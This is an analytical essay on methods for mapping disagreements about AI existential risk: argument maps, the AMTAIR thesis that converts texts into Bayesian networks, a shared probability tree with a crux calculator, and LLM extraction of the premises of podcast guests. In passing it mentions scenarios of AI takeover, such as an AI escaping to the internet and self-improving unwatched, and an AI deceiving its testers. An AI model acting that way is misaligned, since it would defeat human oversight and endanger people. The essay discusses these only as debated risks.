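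Alexander doubts that debating tools have users. He argues that people enjoy taking shots at their opponents online, but hardly anyone sets out to have a long argument, and a debating tool needs two such people who want to take opposite sides of the same question at about the same time. The Society Library avoids this problem by having researchers do the mapping, but its Diablo Canyon map took about 8,000 hours, or some 80 minutes per item, and the team stopped before finishing because its grant ran out. Joyce reports that AI now helps the team build maps ten times as large. Checking that many entries for errors and repetition is also a large job.

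### Finding the point of disagreement

Two people going through an argument map together can classify their disagreements without using numbers. One of them may reject a claim, accept it but think it irrelevant, or find that their main reason is missing from the map, in which case they can add it. Adding a reason to MTAIR's full model was much harder for outsiders, so the simpler argument map has an advantage for structural disagreements.

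At a Society Library hackathon, Ross Dawson and the other participants received all 320 sentences of "AI Will Save the World", an essay by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, along with 128 summarised claims, and added arguments for and against them. Dawson writes in *Argument analysis of Andreessen's 'AI Will Save the World' article* that he had agreed with almost everything on first reading but remained unconvinced. After rereading it closely, he concluded that Andreessen had argued most thoroughly for points that were not central and had largely asserted the central ones. For example, evidence of a moral panic about AI doesn't show that AI is safe, and an AI that is not alive and wants nothing could still act against human interests.

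Counting the claims on which the two men agree would therefore be a misleading measure of how close their views are. But this is one reader's account of one essay, and Andreessen had no chance to say whether Dawson had correctly identified the source of their disagreement.

One reader of Alexander's post was sceptical about apps but valued a shared space for notes. Writing a joint summary lets each side say "that doesn't capture what I meant". It can also make conceding a point feel safer, because both people can see how much of the disagreement remains. Another reader remembered outlining an argument to people at college who accepted the first step, then denied it once they saw the second. A written map would have exposed the reversal, though it might not have revealed what bothered them about the conclusion.

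The BARD experiments tested reasoning but did not test whether people can find the crux of a disagreement. To test this, researchers could give one group of readers two experts' essays and another group a map of the same essays, then ask both groups which claim each expert would have to abandon before changing their conclusion. The experts' own answers would serve as the answer key. The map might well help readers recall the arguments without helping them identify that claim, so the researchers would need to score recall and identification separately.

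## AMTAIR: language models that turn texts into networks (2025)

MTAIR's members and the Society Library's researchers built their maps largely by hand. Valentin Jakob Meyer wanted language models to do this work. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Meyer's master's thesis at the University of Bayreuth, presents AMTAIR, a prototype that turns a written argument into a Bayesian network. Meyer hoped people would use it to compare many experts' views, test policies against each view, and update the networks with forecasts from prediction markets.

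### From a text to a network

*AMTAIR* (Meyer, 2025), the thesis chapter on the system's design, describes these steps:

1. A program converts the document to a standard format and picks out the passages that contain arguments.
2. A language model lists the claims, decides which ones influence which, and writes the result in Argdown, with the possible states of each claim (usually "true" and "false") beside it.
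3. A program reads the Argdown and generates a question for each probability.
4. A language model answers the questions. Meyer calls the result, Argdown with probabilities added, "BayesDown".
5. Standard software builds the network and displays it in a web browser. Each node has a colour between red (improbable) and green (probable), and clicking on it opens its probability table.

In AMTAIR, Meyer uses Argdown's plus sign to mark a cause of the event above it instead of a reason to believe the claim above it. This suits arguments about how a catastrophe would unfold better than arguments about when human-level AI will arrive. A survey in which experts predict an early arrival may be a good reason to expect one, but it doesn't make the AI arrive sooner. MTAIR's arrows could represent such evidence, but AMTAIR's prompt is limited to causes, so the language model has to leave the evidence out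 or misdescribe it.

### Structure before numbers

Meyer extracts the structure and the probabilities separately for several reasons. A missing claim and a wrong probability are different errors, and a reviewer can correct the claims before anyone spends time on the probabilities. Users can also combine the same structure with probabilities from the text, an expert or a prediction market, and some may want only the argument map. The separation would also help to locate disagreements, because two authors could agree on a structure and then check whether their probabilities differ.

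In the published version, however, the separation has a serious drawback. Meyer instructs the language model to "estimate" the probabilities, using a prompt that contains the questions and the Argdown but not the original text. A model given only this prompt has to reproduce the author's figures from its training or generate its own. If someone processed texts by two opposing authors this way, the model might fill in both networks with its own estimates, and a node swap would then compare those estimates instead of the authors' views.

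The printed prompt for the structure has no slot for the document either, so the published code would send the model the instructions without the document. Meyer presumably supplied Carlsmith's report in some other way.

Few authors state all the probabilities that a network needs. Meyer proposes to fill the gaps by maximum entropy, which means choosing the least committed distribution that fits what is known. For a yes/no claim with probability p, the entropy is

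H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 0 if the claim is certain, 0.47 if p is 0.9, and reaches its maximum of 1 if p is 0.5. A claim the author says nothing about therefore gets 50 per cent.

When the overall probabilities of two linked claims are known but the strength of the link is not, maximum entropy makes the claims independent. Suppose an author puts the chance that alignment methods are not ready at 40 per cent and writes, without giving figures, that fast software progress would make this more likely. The method assigns a 40 per cent chance whether or not progress is fast, so the link stays in the diagram but has no effect.

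Meyer calls these estimates conservative, but they depend on how someone divides up the question. Five unstated steps in a row, each at 50 per cent, give a 3 per cent chance of catastrophe, and splitting one step in two would halve that chance. A timeline node with the states "before 2040" and "later" would put the chance of early arrival at 50 per cent, and adding a third state, "the 2040s", would lower it to 33 per cent.

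The gaps also create false agreements and disagreements. Two authors who are silent on a question both get 50 per cent and seem to agree. If one had written 90 per cent, a node swap could trace part of their dispute to a question the other never discussed. Leaving the gaps visible would be better for comparing authors.

### What came from Carlsmith and what did not

Meyer's main example is a 23-node network built from Carlsmith's report on power-seeking AI. It includes all six of the report's premises in some form, along with topics such as competition between developers, deception by AI and warning shots (visible failures of weaker systems).

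The system generated over 100 probability questions for this network. The notebook published with the thesis shows 18 links between the 23 nodes, and a network of that shape needs 57 probabilities. The question-writing code would produce 130 questions for it, because it writes separate questions for "true" and "false" and also writes questions about overall probabilities that can be calculated from the tables. Carlsmith's argument has six probabilities. His 65 per cent for high-impact failures, for example, fits at most one of the eight rows in the table for misaligned power-seeking, the row in which capable systems exist, alignment is difficult and people deploy the systems. A language model or a person had to supply the other seven.

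The node for deployment decisions shows what such additions look like:

| Incentives to build | AI deceives people | Probability of deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Yes | 0.90 |
| Strong | No | 0.75 |
| Weak | Yes | 0.60 |
| Weak | No | 0.30 |

The values are plausible, but none is among Carlsmith's six estimates. The node also has an overall probability of 0.70. If Carlsmith's 80 per cent is the chance of strong incentives, and deception is independent of incentives, this implies a 22 per cent chance of deception, which is not among his estimates either.

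Later in the same chapter, Meyer attributes 0.7 to "Carlsmith's original model" and describes it as the probability that people deploy a misaligned system. Meyer then estimates that mandatory safety certification would reduce this probability to between 0.1 and 0.2, and so the risk of catastrophe from about 5 to about 1.2 per cent. Carlsmith did not give the 0.7, but Meyer's policy estimate depends on it. This mistake would be easier to avoid if each number had a label showing whether the author stated it, someone inferred it or the software filled it in.

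The node descriptions also lose details that affect the probabilities. Carlsmith's third premise is that aligned systems will be *much* harder to build, but the node says only "harder". The node for high-impact power-seeking leaves out the $1 trillion threshold, and the node for APS systems leaves out the 2070 date in Carlsmith's first premise. Without a date, the network can't distinguish someone who expects such systems in 2030 from someone who expects them in 2090.

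The notebook's extraction step stops with an error on a placeholder document, and a finished map of Carlsmith's argument appears in the next step. Readers therefore cannot tell from the notebook how much of the map a language model wrote and how much a person corrected.

The next program in the notebook also loses links. It works out what causes what by counting the spaces before each line, and it ignores lines that have none. This removes the link from disempowerment to catastrophe, so the resulting table lists no causes for catastrophe. Three other links disappear the same way. Under AMTAIR's rule, one of them would have meant that power-seeking AI causes barriers to understanding AI, presumably the reverse of what Carlsmith meant. Restoring all four would bring the total to 22 links, but Meyer reports 29.

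### An excerpt that does not add up

Meyer also printed an excerpt from the BayesDown file, in which the link from disempowerment to catastrophe is present. It gives disempowerment a probability of 0.208. Catastrophe has a probability of 0.95 if disempowerment happens and 0 if it does not. Meyer did not work out what these figures imply, but the sum is short:

0.208 × 0.95 + 0.792 × 0 = 0.198

The excerpt gives the probability of catastrophe as 0.05, about a quarter of that.

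The wrong figure is 0.208, which is the product of Carlsmith's first three estimates, 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40. That product is his probability that APS systems are feasible, that people have strong incentives to build them and that aligned ones are much harder to build, all together. Disempowerment also requires his fourth and fifth premises, at 0.65 and 0.40. Including them gives 0.054, and multiplying by 0.95 gives 0.051, which matches his 5 per cent.

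A reader who checked each number for plausibility might miss this kind of error. The figures 0.05 and 0.95 are both Carlsmith's, and 0.208 is the correct product of three of his numbers, attached to the wrong claim. The probabilities of "true" and "false" also add up to 1 at each node, so the excerpt passes the simplest automatic check. Meyer left detecting other inconsistencies to a future system.

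The effect of the error depends on how someone uses the file. Software that calculates probabilities from the tables would ignore both 0.208 and 0.05, because both nodes have parents, and its answer would depend on the tables further up. But Meyer's display code uses the stated figure to label and colour each node. Someone viewing the network would see disempowerment at 0.21 next to catastrophe at 0.05, with nothing to show that they conflict.

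This would be easy to fix. AMTAIR already collects the overall probabilities, so a program could calculate each one from the tables and flag any that differ from the stated value.

The check would also have caught a mistake in Meyer's simplest example, a standard exercise about rain, a sprinkler and wet grass. The published table gives a probability of 0.448 that the sprinkler is on and 0.322 that the grass is wet. Calculating from the conditional probabilities in the same table gives 0.322 for the sprinkler and 0.453 for the grass, so it seems the two published figures were swapped.

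The input for this example is a short description without numbers, which mentions that people "usually" leave the sprinkler off when it rains. In the output, the probability that the sprinkler is on when it rains is 0.01. This is much lower than "usually" suggests, but it matches a widely used textbook version of the exercise, as do nearly all the other probabilities in the output. The example therefore shows that the system can represent a known network, but provides little evidence that it can infer probabilities from a text.

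People make similar mistakes without software. *Context and Theoretical Foundations*, the thesis's background chapter, lists Carlsmith's estimates as 80, 95, 40, 65, 50 and 65 per cent. All but the 50 are his numbers, but the chapter attaches most of them to different claims. The first is for transformative AI "this century" instead of APS systems by 2070. The six estimates multiply to 6.4 per cent, but the chapter gives 5.

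### How well the extraction works

To see how much people agree when they do this work by hand, Meyer asked two readers, Johannes and Jelena Meyer, to map a 2022 paper by Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen on how near-term AI could add to existential risk. Each took four to six hours. According to *The Validation Frontier*, an appendix to the thesis, the readers agreed on about 85 per cent of the main causal links and, allowing for differences in wording, about 70 per cent of the nodes. Their probabilities correlated at only about 0.6, and some differed by as much as 30 percentage points. The 2022 paper gives few figures, so the readers had to put numbers on phrases such as "may intensify cyber warfare".

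These results support the decision to separate structure from numbers. However, *Bucknall Case Study*, another appendix, prints two versions of the map that match almost word for word, including the node descriptions. If these are the two readers' maps, the readers can hardly have worked independently. The two versions may instead be one map printed twice. The appendix gives "Corporate_Power" as an example of a name that only one reader chose, but it appears in neither version.

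*The Validation Frontier* reports that AMTAIR had F1 scores of about 0.75 to 0.80 for the structure of clearly written arguments. An F1 score combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items that the system found. Performance was about 20 per cent worse on informal blog posts. The system's probabilities were within 0.15 of the experts' in 70 per cent of cases. Meyer does not say how many texts these scores are based on. The scores are hard to interpret because, in the design chapter, Meyer calls comprehensive validation future work and describes what an assessment "would likely" find.

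Even if the scores are accurate, they allow large errors in the conclusion. If each link has an 80 per cent chance of being extracted correctly, independently of the others, a chain of five links will be entirely correct only about a third of the time. A tolerance of 0.15 is also too wide for small probabilities. The excerpt gives catastrophe a probability of 0.05, while its other figures imply 0.198. These differ by less than 0.15, so either would count as an accurate extraction of the other.

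Meyer found that the system handles explicit causal claims well but implied ones poorly. In *Discussion*, the chapter on limitations, Meyer gives the example of a sentence saying that current methods might achieve alignment, but that economic incentives make technical solutions insufficient. AMTAIR might extract one claim about alignment and another about incentives but miss the connection between them, which is the point of the sentence. Meyer argues that such failures can be useful when they expose a real ambiguity in the text, and that the usual alternative is no formal map at all.

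The default models in the published code are GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus. Much stronger models have since replaced them and might miss fewer implied links, but switching to them would not fix a prompt that leaves out the text or a program that drops lines.

Other researchers have tested parts of the task separately. *The Argument is the Explanation* (2025), which applies argument extraction to risk assessment, reports an F1 score of 0.94 for extracting arguments from a collection of annotated essays, and 0.81 for sorting the relations between arguments into three classes on a different collection. Neither task requires working out how probable an author thinks a claim is.

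Some studies use language models to build networks that represent the world rather than an author's beliefs. *Bayesian Network Structure Discovery Using Large Language Models* (2025) presents a method in which a language model proposes a network's structure, with or without data. *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025) derives the probabilities from information the model learned in training. Success at these tasks would not show that a model can represent an expert's beliefs faithfully. If the model replaces an author's unusual estimate with a more sensible one, the network may forecast better, but it no longer shows where that author disagrees with others.

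### Comparing two authors

Locating a disagreement requires comparing networks from at least two people who disagree, which Meyer did not do. In *Discussion*, Meyer describes what such a comparison "would reveal", including that experts probably agree more about causes than about probabilities. *Conclusion*, the final chapter, lists this prediction among the thesis's empirical findings but attributes it to "theoretical analysis". In *From Prototype to Platform*, a plan for further research, Meyer writes that future systems could find the cruxes that divide research communities.

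A comparison of authors' networks would first need to measure how much the extraction varies. Language models can produce different maps from the same text on different runs, and Meyer's prompt describes each map as one possible interpretation. If two readers of one paper can differ by 30 percentage points on a probability, a 30-point gap between two authors' networks may come from the extraction rather than from any disagreement between the authors. Running the system several times on each text would show whether networks differ more between authors than between runs on the same text.

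The next problem is to match nodes that state the same claim in different words. Meyer suggests using embeddings, which represent each description as a list of numbers so that descriptions with similar meanings have similar lists. A program could then flag "Catastrophic_Outcomes" in one map and "Catastrophic_Risk" in another as probably the same claim. Meyer also proposes counting how many changes would turn one map into the other, and checking whether both contain the same causal paths.

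These methods work less well when experts divide up the argument differently. *The Validation Frontier* gives an example in which two experts map the same short passage about AI that seeks resources and tries to preserve itself. One expert draws a single cause of catastrophe, an AI that pursues both goals without being aligned. The other draws three causes, one for resources, one for self-preservation and one for failed alignment. With yes/no nodes, the first expert's table for catastrophe has two rows and the second's has eight, so neither table can replace the other. Someone would have to decide which combination of the second expert's causes corresponds to the first expert's single cause.

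Similarly worded claims can also be very different forecasts, such as "AGI before 2030" and "AGI before 2060." Good Judgment's superforecasters thought APS systems by 2070 were twice as likely as artificial general intelligence by then, so a program that treated the two as the same node would make the group's forecasts look inconsistent.

Meyer's plan for further research includes shared vocabularies for frequently used concepts, which would remove some of this guesswork. A researcher could define a list of claims first and then have a language model look for each author's position on them. That would make the answers easier to compare, but it would leave out an author's main reason if it was not on the list, and the researcher would still have to ask the authors whether the definitions match what they meant.

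## A shared probability tree with a crux calculator (2026)

Sean Herrington and eight teammates drew one small probability tree for everyone and put it on a website that let visitors enter their own numbers and compare them with someone else's. AMTAIR, by contrast, builds a separate network from each text.

The team worked together at AI Safety Camp, an online programme that ran from January to April 2026. Herrington originally planned to map the unspoken assumptions behind predictions of doom and find a minimal set that human extinction would require. In May 2026, Herrington's *We made a map of the doom debate* instead presented a tree that assumes almost nothing about AI.

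### A structure meant for everyone

The team wanted one framework for people who agree on very little. The computer scientist Yann LeCun puts the chance of extinction below 0.01 per cent, while Roman Yampolskiy, a co-author of the 2017 paper on Bostrom and Goertzel, puts it above 99.99. Herrington's name for a structure that both could accept is "worldview independence". The team concluded that every part of such a structure has to be a mathematical statement, because people agree on little else. The basic step is

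P(E) = P(A) × P(E | A) + P(not A) × P(E | not A)

Here E is the danger in question and A is a set of possible worlds, such as those in which AI makes E more likely. The equation is true whatever A is. The tree applies it four times:

1. Does AI make the danger more likely? If so, the world is "AI-driven".
2. In an AI-driven world, does most of the danger come from a single AI or from several?
3. If it comes from a single AI, does that AI have an internal model of the danger it is causing? A simple missile-detection system that a nuclear power has entrusted with retaliation would not.
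4. If it has such a model, does it expect the danger to occur? A misaligned superintelligence of the traditional kind would, but an AI that has made a mistake would not.

The tree's four splits give five end points. A user enters a probability for each split and a chance of catastrophe at each end point, nine numbers in all. Anyone who finds this too detailed can set a number higher up the tree, which overrides everything beneath it. Users can also switch between that number and the one their detailed entries imply, to see whether their overall estimate fits their other beliefs.

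Four labels change the wording of the tree. The danger can be an existential catastrophe, everyone's death or the release of a bioweapon. The timeframe is a period such as 30 years. The perspective label shows whether the numbers are an inside view, based only on the user's own model of how things work, or an outside view, which also allows for considerations beyond that model. The fourth label is the author's name. Two sets of numbers are comparable only if the danger and the timeframe match.

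Every split in the tree has to cover all the possibilities, so while building it the team noticed that they had been assuming a dangerous AI would want the disaster. They had hardly considered that a powerful and otherwise aligned AI might cause one through a terrible mistake, and they now think this considerably more likely than before. Herrington compares the old assumption to a chimpanzee reasoning that creatures clever enough to reach the Moon would never be stupid enough to change the climate of their own planet.

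### Sensitivity, cruxes and ranges

The website offers three measures, which are easiest to follow on a single split. In this invented example, person A's total is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.25, and person B's is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.06.

| Input | A | B | A's sensitivity | A's fall on adopting B's number | B's rise on adopting A's number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World is AI-driven | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.024 |
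| Catastrophe if AI-driven | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.160 | 0.100 |
| Catastrophe otherwise | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.006 | 0.015 |
| Sum | | | | 0.241 | 0.139 |

The sensitivity figures are based on only one person's numbers, while the crux analysis compares two saved worldviews by swapping one node at a time. For each node, a green bar shows how far A's total would move towards B's if A adopted B's number, and an amber bar shows how far B's total would move if B adopted A's number. In a tree like this, each bar is the person's sensitivity multiplied by the difference between the two numbers. For example, A's bar for the first input is 0.25 × 0.30 = 0.075.

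The same rule applies to an example in Herrington's post, where A puts the chance of catastrophe in a world with several dangerous AIs at 10 per cent and B puts it at 15. Adopting B's figure would move A's total by 2.2 percentage points, and adopting A's would move B's by 2.4. Dividing each shift by the 5-point difference gives the probability each person assigns to such a world, about 44 per cent for A and 48 per cent for B. They nearly agree on how likely such a world is and differ mainly on how dangerous it would be.

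The bars are in percentage points, so they are not much use for comparing two people with low estimates. Someone at 0.01 per cent and someone at 1 per cent differ a hundredfold, but the gap between them is less than one point. The ratios used earlier for Bostrom and Goertzel would show this difference clearly.

The third measure, uncertainty reduction, requires users to enter a range for each number. Suppose A finds anything from 0.7 to 0.9 plausible for the first input, 0.2 to 0.4 for the second and 0.04 to 0.06 for the third. If all the numbers can take their extreme values at once, which the website calls the worst case, A's total lies between 0.152 and 0.366. Fixing the second input at 0.30 would shrink this range to a quarter of its width, while fixing the first at 0.80 would shrink it only to about three quarters. A should therefore investigate how dangerous AI-driven worlds are before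 investigating how likely they are.

The team generally recommends another mode, which treats the ends of each range as 10th and 90th percentiles and draws the numbers independently in a Monte Carlo simulation. This gives narrower results because independent draws rarely produce several extremes at once. But if A's doubts about the first two inputs both come from not knowing how hard alignment is, the resulting range will be too narrow.

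### Why the bars do not add up

A and B are 0.19 apart, but A's three changes add up to 0.241 and B's to 0.139. Both sums are correct. They don't match the gap because each bar shows the effect of changing one number while the other two stay the same, and that effect depends on the values of the other two.

A thinks catastrophe is 25 percentage points more likely in an AI-driven world than in any other, so moving the first input from 0.8 to 0.5 lowers A's total by 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075. If A had already accepted B's figure of 0.10 for AI-driven worlds, the difference would be only 5 points, and the same move would lower the total by just 0.015. Adding up A's bars therefore counts much of the same reduction twice. B thinks AI-driven worlds are less common and less dangerous than A does, and raising both numbers together would add more to B's total than the sum of B's bars suggests.

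Replacing A's numbers one at a time always accounts for the full gap of 0.19, but each input's share again depends on the order. The Shapley value averages an input's share over all six orders. It is 0.0495 (26 per cent of the gap) for the chance of an AI-driven world, 0.130 (68 per cent) for the danger in such a world and 0.0105 (6 per cent) for the danger elsewhere.

In this small example, averaging the two bars for each input gives the same result. B's bar is also the amount by which A's total would fall if A adopted that number last, after accepting B's other two. Averaging the first and last positions is enough because the example multiplies no more than two inputs together. The full tree multiplies up to five, so the averages may not add up to the gap. An exact answer requires calculating the total for all 512 ways of combining A's and B's nine numbers, which a computer can do almost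 instantly. Adding this calculation to the website would let users read the bars as shares of their disagreement, which they can't safely do now.

Even a correct share doesn't predict what would happen in a conversation. Budhathoki and colleagues assume that one mechanism can change without affecting the others, which is reasonable for many physical systems but less so for beliefs. If B persuades A that AI-driven worlds are less dangerous because alignment is easy, A may also become less sure that AI makes catastrophe more likely at all. A's total would then fall by more than the bar for that input shows.

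### Agreement that widens the gap

Agreeing on one estimate can widen the gap between two people's totals. Suppose B is especially worried about nuclear war and puts the chance of catastrophe in a world that is not AI-driven at 0.08 instead of 0.02. B's total is then 0.09, compared with A's 0.25, a gap of 0.16. If A adopts B's 0.08, A's total rises to 0.256 and the gap grows to 0.166. If B instead adopts A's 0.05, B's total falls to 0.075 and the gap grows to 0.175.

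This happens because B is less worried than A overall but more worried on this point, which hides part of their disagreement about AI. The website draws such bars to the left instead of the right. The Shapley value for this input is also negative, at −0.0105, while the values for the other two inputs add up to 0.1705. A facilitator who wanted the two totals to converge would steer the conversation away from nuclear war, but one who wanted both people to have accurate beliefs would have no reason to do so.

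### Missing questions and irrelevant ones

Commenters on the post objected mainly to the choice of questions. One praised the interface but thought it was basically irrelevant whether a superintelligence has an internal model of the catastrophe. This commenter wanted questions about whether takeoff will be slow or fast, how likely today's alignment techniques are to keep working, and whether governments will start to take extinction risk seriously. Another saw no use in either of the last two splits and thought the most important questions were whether governments would agree on a sufficiently strong treaty banning dangerous AI and how hard alignment is.

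One author replied that the question about an internal model came from realising that "AI" includes older programs such as the chess computer Deep Blue. A missile-detection system with no understanding of what it is doing seemed to the team a different kind of danger from a system that has such understanding. The first reader answered that misaligned superintelligence and specialised AI should be separate categories, and that the former was much more likely to cause a catastrophe. The author agreed that the scenarios were very different, but said that the tree has to separate them because the common meaning of "AI" covers both. The author also conceded that some parts of any shared structure will be meaningless to some people and essential to others.

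An irrelevant split does little harm to the calculation. Someone who thinks an AI's knowledge of the danger makes no difference can enter the same chance of catastrophe on both sides, and the split won't affect the total. A missing question does more harm, because the disagreement about it is hidden in another number. In the worked example, the largest share of the gap came from the chance of catastrophe in an AI-driven world, which A put at 0.30 and B at 0.10. Any of the disputes below would produce those figures.

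| Question missing from the tree | A's probability of yes | B's probability of yes | Chance of catastrophe both accept if yes | If no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will transformative AI arrive within 30 years? | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Will alignment methods be unready? | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| Will governments fail to agree on an effective ban? | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.02 |

In each row, A and B agree about everything in an AI-driven world except one question. The crux analysis would show the same bars for every row and attribute 68 per cent of the gap to how dangerous AI-driven worlds are, which nearly restates that A is more worried about AI than B.

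This drawback comes from the tree's worldview independence. The equation behind the tree holds whatever A stands for, even rain in Paris next Tuesday, so accepting it commits nobody to anything. A tree becomes informative about a dispute when it splits on the disputed claims, but those are the claims whose relevance or wording people are most likely to reject. Carlsmith's premises, for example, include alignment difficulty and the response to accidents, but Soares would not answer them in the form Carlsmith gave them. One compromise would be to keep the shared tree at the top and let each pair of users add their own questions beneath it, but the team describes no way to do this on the website.

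The shared tree also depends on definitions that people may interpret differently. Herrington admits that "AI-driven" is hard to define precisely and that the team debated it several times. Applying the term requires comparing the actual world with one in which AI did not affect the danger, so even after a catastrophe people might not know whether it applied. "Expects" is also unclear, because the team's fuller definition depends on whether the AI knows that its actions change the probability of catastrophe. An AI that knowingly accepted a 5 per cent risk of extinction for some great benefit would meet this definition, although it would not expect extinction in the ordinary sense. Two users who interpret these terms differently could put the same scenario on different branches, and the crux analysis would report their difference over definitions as a disagreement about AI.

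### A timeframe is not a timeline

Herrington describes timelines as one of the biggest debates about AI, and the team built the tree around the chance of catastrophe within a chosen number of years. But the timeframe is only a label, so changing "30 years" to "10 years" leaves every probability the same until the user enters new ones. No node gives the probability that transformative AI arrives by a certain date, so the crux analysis cannot identify timelines as the source of a disagreement.

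When the first reader asked about slow or fast takeoff, the author pointed to the timeframe label. The label doesn't answer the question, because two people can expect human-level AI in the same year but disagree about whether superintelligence will follow within weeks or decades.

Users could still learn something about timelines by filling in the tree twice, for different periods. If two people's totals are far apart for the next 30 years but nearly equal for the next 100, they probably disagree mostly about when the danger will come. They would have to make this comparison themselves, because the website's bars compare the nodes of two worldviews, not two periods.

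### A second tree from the same team

The team searched for a common structure, but its members did not all arrive at the same one. In *are we locked into p doom*, a participant describes an earlier joint tree that began with "Dangerous AI occurs". The branch about the AI's capabilities had a dozen nodes. The branch about the external environment had two nodes, one for whether human policy would be favourable and one for whether development could continue. The participant thought both were arguably certain already. Attempts to extend the tree led to arguments over words, such as what counts as a goal and whether an AI that is indifferent to people is misaligned.

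The participant then sorted the nodes into three kinds: empirical claims about the present, conditional claims, which are forecasts, and definitional claims, which are concepts stated as facts. According to *are we locked into p doom*, nobody can meaningfully assign a probability to a definitional claim, such as the claim that sufficiently capable AI will develop instrumental goals (goals that serve as steps towards other goals). This seems too strict. The example is vague, but once people agree on what "sufficiently capable" and "instrumental goals" mean, it is a prediction that could turn out false.

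The alternative tree starts from the environment and multiplies the probabilities that dangerous conditions can change, that AI has enough influence to change them, and that they get worse faster than people can correct them. The participant dropped an earlier threshold for irrecoverable harm because people could dispute any threshold. In the accompanying tool, users enter their confidence at two points in time and see which node changed most. The tool has no node for when AI reaches a given level. The participant presents the results as statements of confidence, not forecasts.

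A user could not swap nodes between the two tools, because the shared tree includes questions about how many AIs cause most of the danger and what those AIs know, while the alternative is meant to work the same way regardless of the AI's intentions or the number of systems. A structural disagreement remained even among nine people who had spent months on the same project.

### Numbers from models and numbers from people

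Visitors can load ready-made worldviews of prominent figures and run the crux analysis on them. An AI generated these estimates from the figures' public statements. The website's makers say that the estimates are there only for interest and that the figures have not endorsed them.

The warning matters because, as in AMTAIR, invented numbers can create false disagreements. Suppose A had said only that the risk was 25 per cent. The numbers 0.5, 0.48 and 0.02 give that total, and the whole gap with B then comes from the danger in AI-driven worlds. The numbers 1, 0.25 and 0.02 give the same total, but the Shapley method then attributes 41 per cent of the gap to whether the world is AI-driven. A language model has to choose between such sets of numbers, and the result of its choice appears on the screen as a crux between two named people.

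Users who enter their own numbers avoid this problem, and the team could collect all nine numbers in a short survey. The team does not seem to have published any user data, so we don't yet know which nodes real people disagree about most often. A useful study would ask pairs of users to name their main disagreement before seeing the bars, then ask again after they had discussed the node with the longest bar. If they kept naming takeoff speed or a treaty, the team would know to add questions about those.

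## Extracting the premises of podcast guests (2025 to 2026)

In *Why They Disagree* (2025), the organisation researchers Truong, Puranam and Koçak used language models to extract prominent people's reasons from their public statements. Herrington's team had also had language models read such statements for its ready-made worldviews, but had asked for probabilities. The study used interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, which usually last two to three hours and feature many of the best-known people on both sides of the debate about AI risk. The first version came out in December 2025, and a revision in September 2026 covered many more conclusions and changed some of the results.

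### Five kinds of premise

Truong and colleagues treat an opinion as the conclusion of a chain of premises. Argument-mapping tools mostly label the links between claims, but this method also labels the claims themselves, as one of five types:

- A factual premise asserts that something is or was the case, such as that jet engines became safe through decades of small improvements.
- A forecast asserts that something will happen, without giving a cause. An example is that superintelligent systems will be unpredictable.
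- A causal premise asserts that one thing produces, prevents or changes another. For example, slow progress gives people time to develop safety measures.
- A definitional premise fixes what a term means, such as that "existential risk" means the destruction of humanity.
- An evaluative premise calls something good or bad, such as that it is bad for people to lose meaning and purpose.

The types matter because they call for different remedies. Research may settle a dispute about facts or causes, a dispute about values may need negotiation, and people who use a word differently may only need a translation.

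A premise's type depends on how the speaker uses it, not on how well established it is. Roman Yampolskiy's claim that controlling superintelligence is fundamentally impossible counts as factual because he asserts it as a standing truth. A "factual" disagreement in this study may therefore be impossible to settle from existing records.

Speakers also leave premises out. The language models infer what else would have to be true for the argument to be coherent, and label these premises implicit. In the 2025 version, 96 per cent of the chains contained at least one implicit premise. About half of the causal premises and more than 90 per cent of the value judgements were implicit.

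### From transcripts to roots

Language models first summarise what each guest said about AI, then extract chains of premises from the summaries, and finally label each conclusion by topic and as optimistic, pessimistic or neutral. At most stages, two models work separately on the same task, and a third compares their answers and writes the final one. In the 2025 version, the first two were DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the third was GPT-4.1.

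The 2026 version has 1,943 conclusions, of which 209 concern existential risk: 87 optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. The researchers paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones, which gave 9,182 pairs. The models classified 7,526 of these as real disagreements. In the others, the two guests made compatible claims or were talking about different things.

For each disagreeing pair, the models list the "divergences", the points where the two sets of premises conflict. They then classify a divergence as derivative if settling another one would resolve it, and as a root otherwise. The 7,526 pairs have 12,761 roots, or about 1.7 per pair.

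The models, for example, divide the disagreement between Marc Andreessen and Eliezer Yudkowsky into two root disagreements and two that depend on them. In the first root disagreement, Andreessen holds that arguments for an AI catastrophe contradict themselves, while Yudkowsky describes a sequence in which an AI finds security flaws, reaches the internet and improves itself where nobody is watching. Their disagreement about whether such an AI could plausibly kill everyone depends on this one. The second root disagreement is about whether arguments of this kind can be tested, and their dispute about whether to define these arguments as unfalsifiable speculation depends on it.

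In the toy network of Experts 1 and 2, the differences that would disappear could be calculated, but here a language model has to predict what a person would think after changing their mind. The prediction is doubtful in this case because Andreessen could concede that Yudkowsky's story has no contradictions and still think it very unlikely.

### LeCun against Yampolskiy

The 2025 version includes the chains extracted for Yann LeCun and Yampolskiy. LeCun's has 12 premises, including that human-level AI will come gradually, that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that designers can control how AI behaves. Another is that society will improve its safeguards as systems become more capable, much as engineers did with jet engines. LeCun concludes that scenarios in which superintelligence suddenly appears and wipes out humanity are implausible.

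Yampolskiy's chain has 31 premises. They include the claims that nobody can control a superintelligence, that one failure could be irreversible, and that no test can rule out that a system is deceiving its testers. He also assumes that safety work lags far behind capabilities and that a global pause is not feasible. He concludes that superintelligent AI brings overwhelming risks that people cannot adequately control.

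In the 2026 version, the first root for this pair is whether capability arrives gradually enough for safety work to keep up. The 2025 version allowed only one root per pair, and for this pair it was whether people can control advanced AI at all. Yampolskiy holds that control is impossible in principle. If so, extra time will not help, and he could accept LeCun's view of the pace of progress without changing his own conclusion. The pace would then be a root but not a crux for him. It might well be a crux for LeCun, whose confidence in safeguards depends on having time to improve them.

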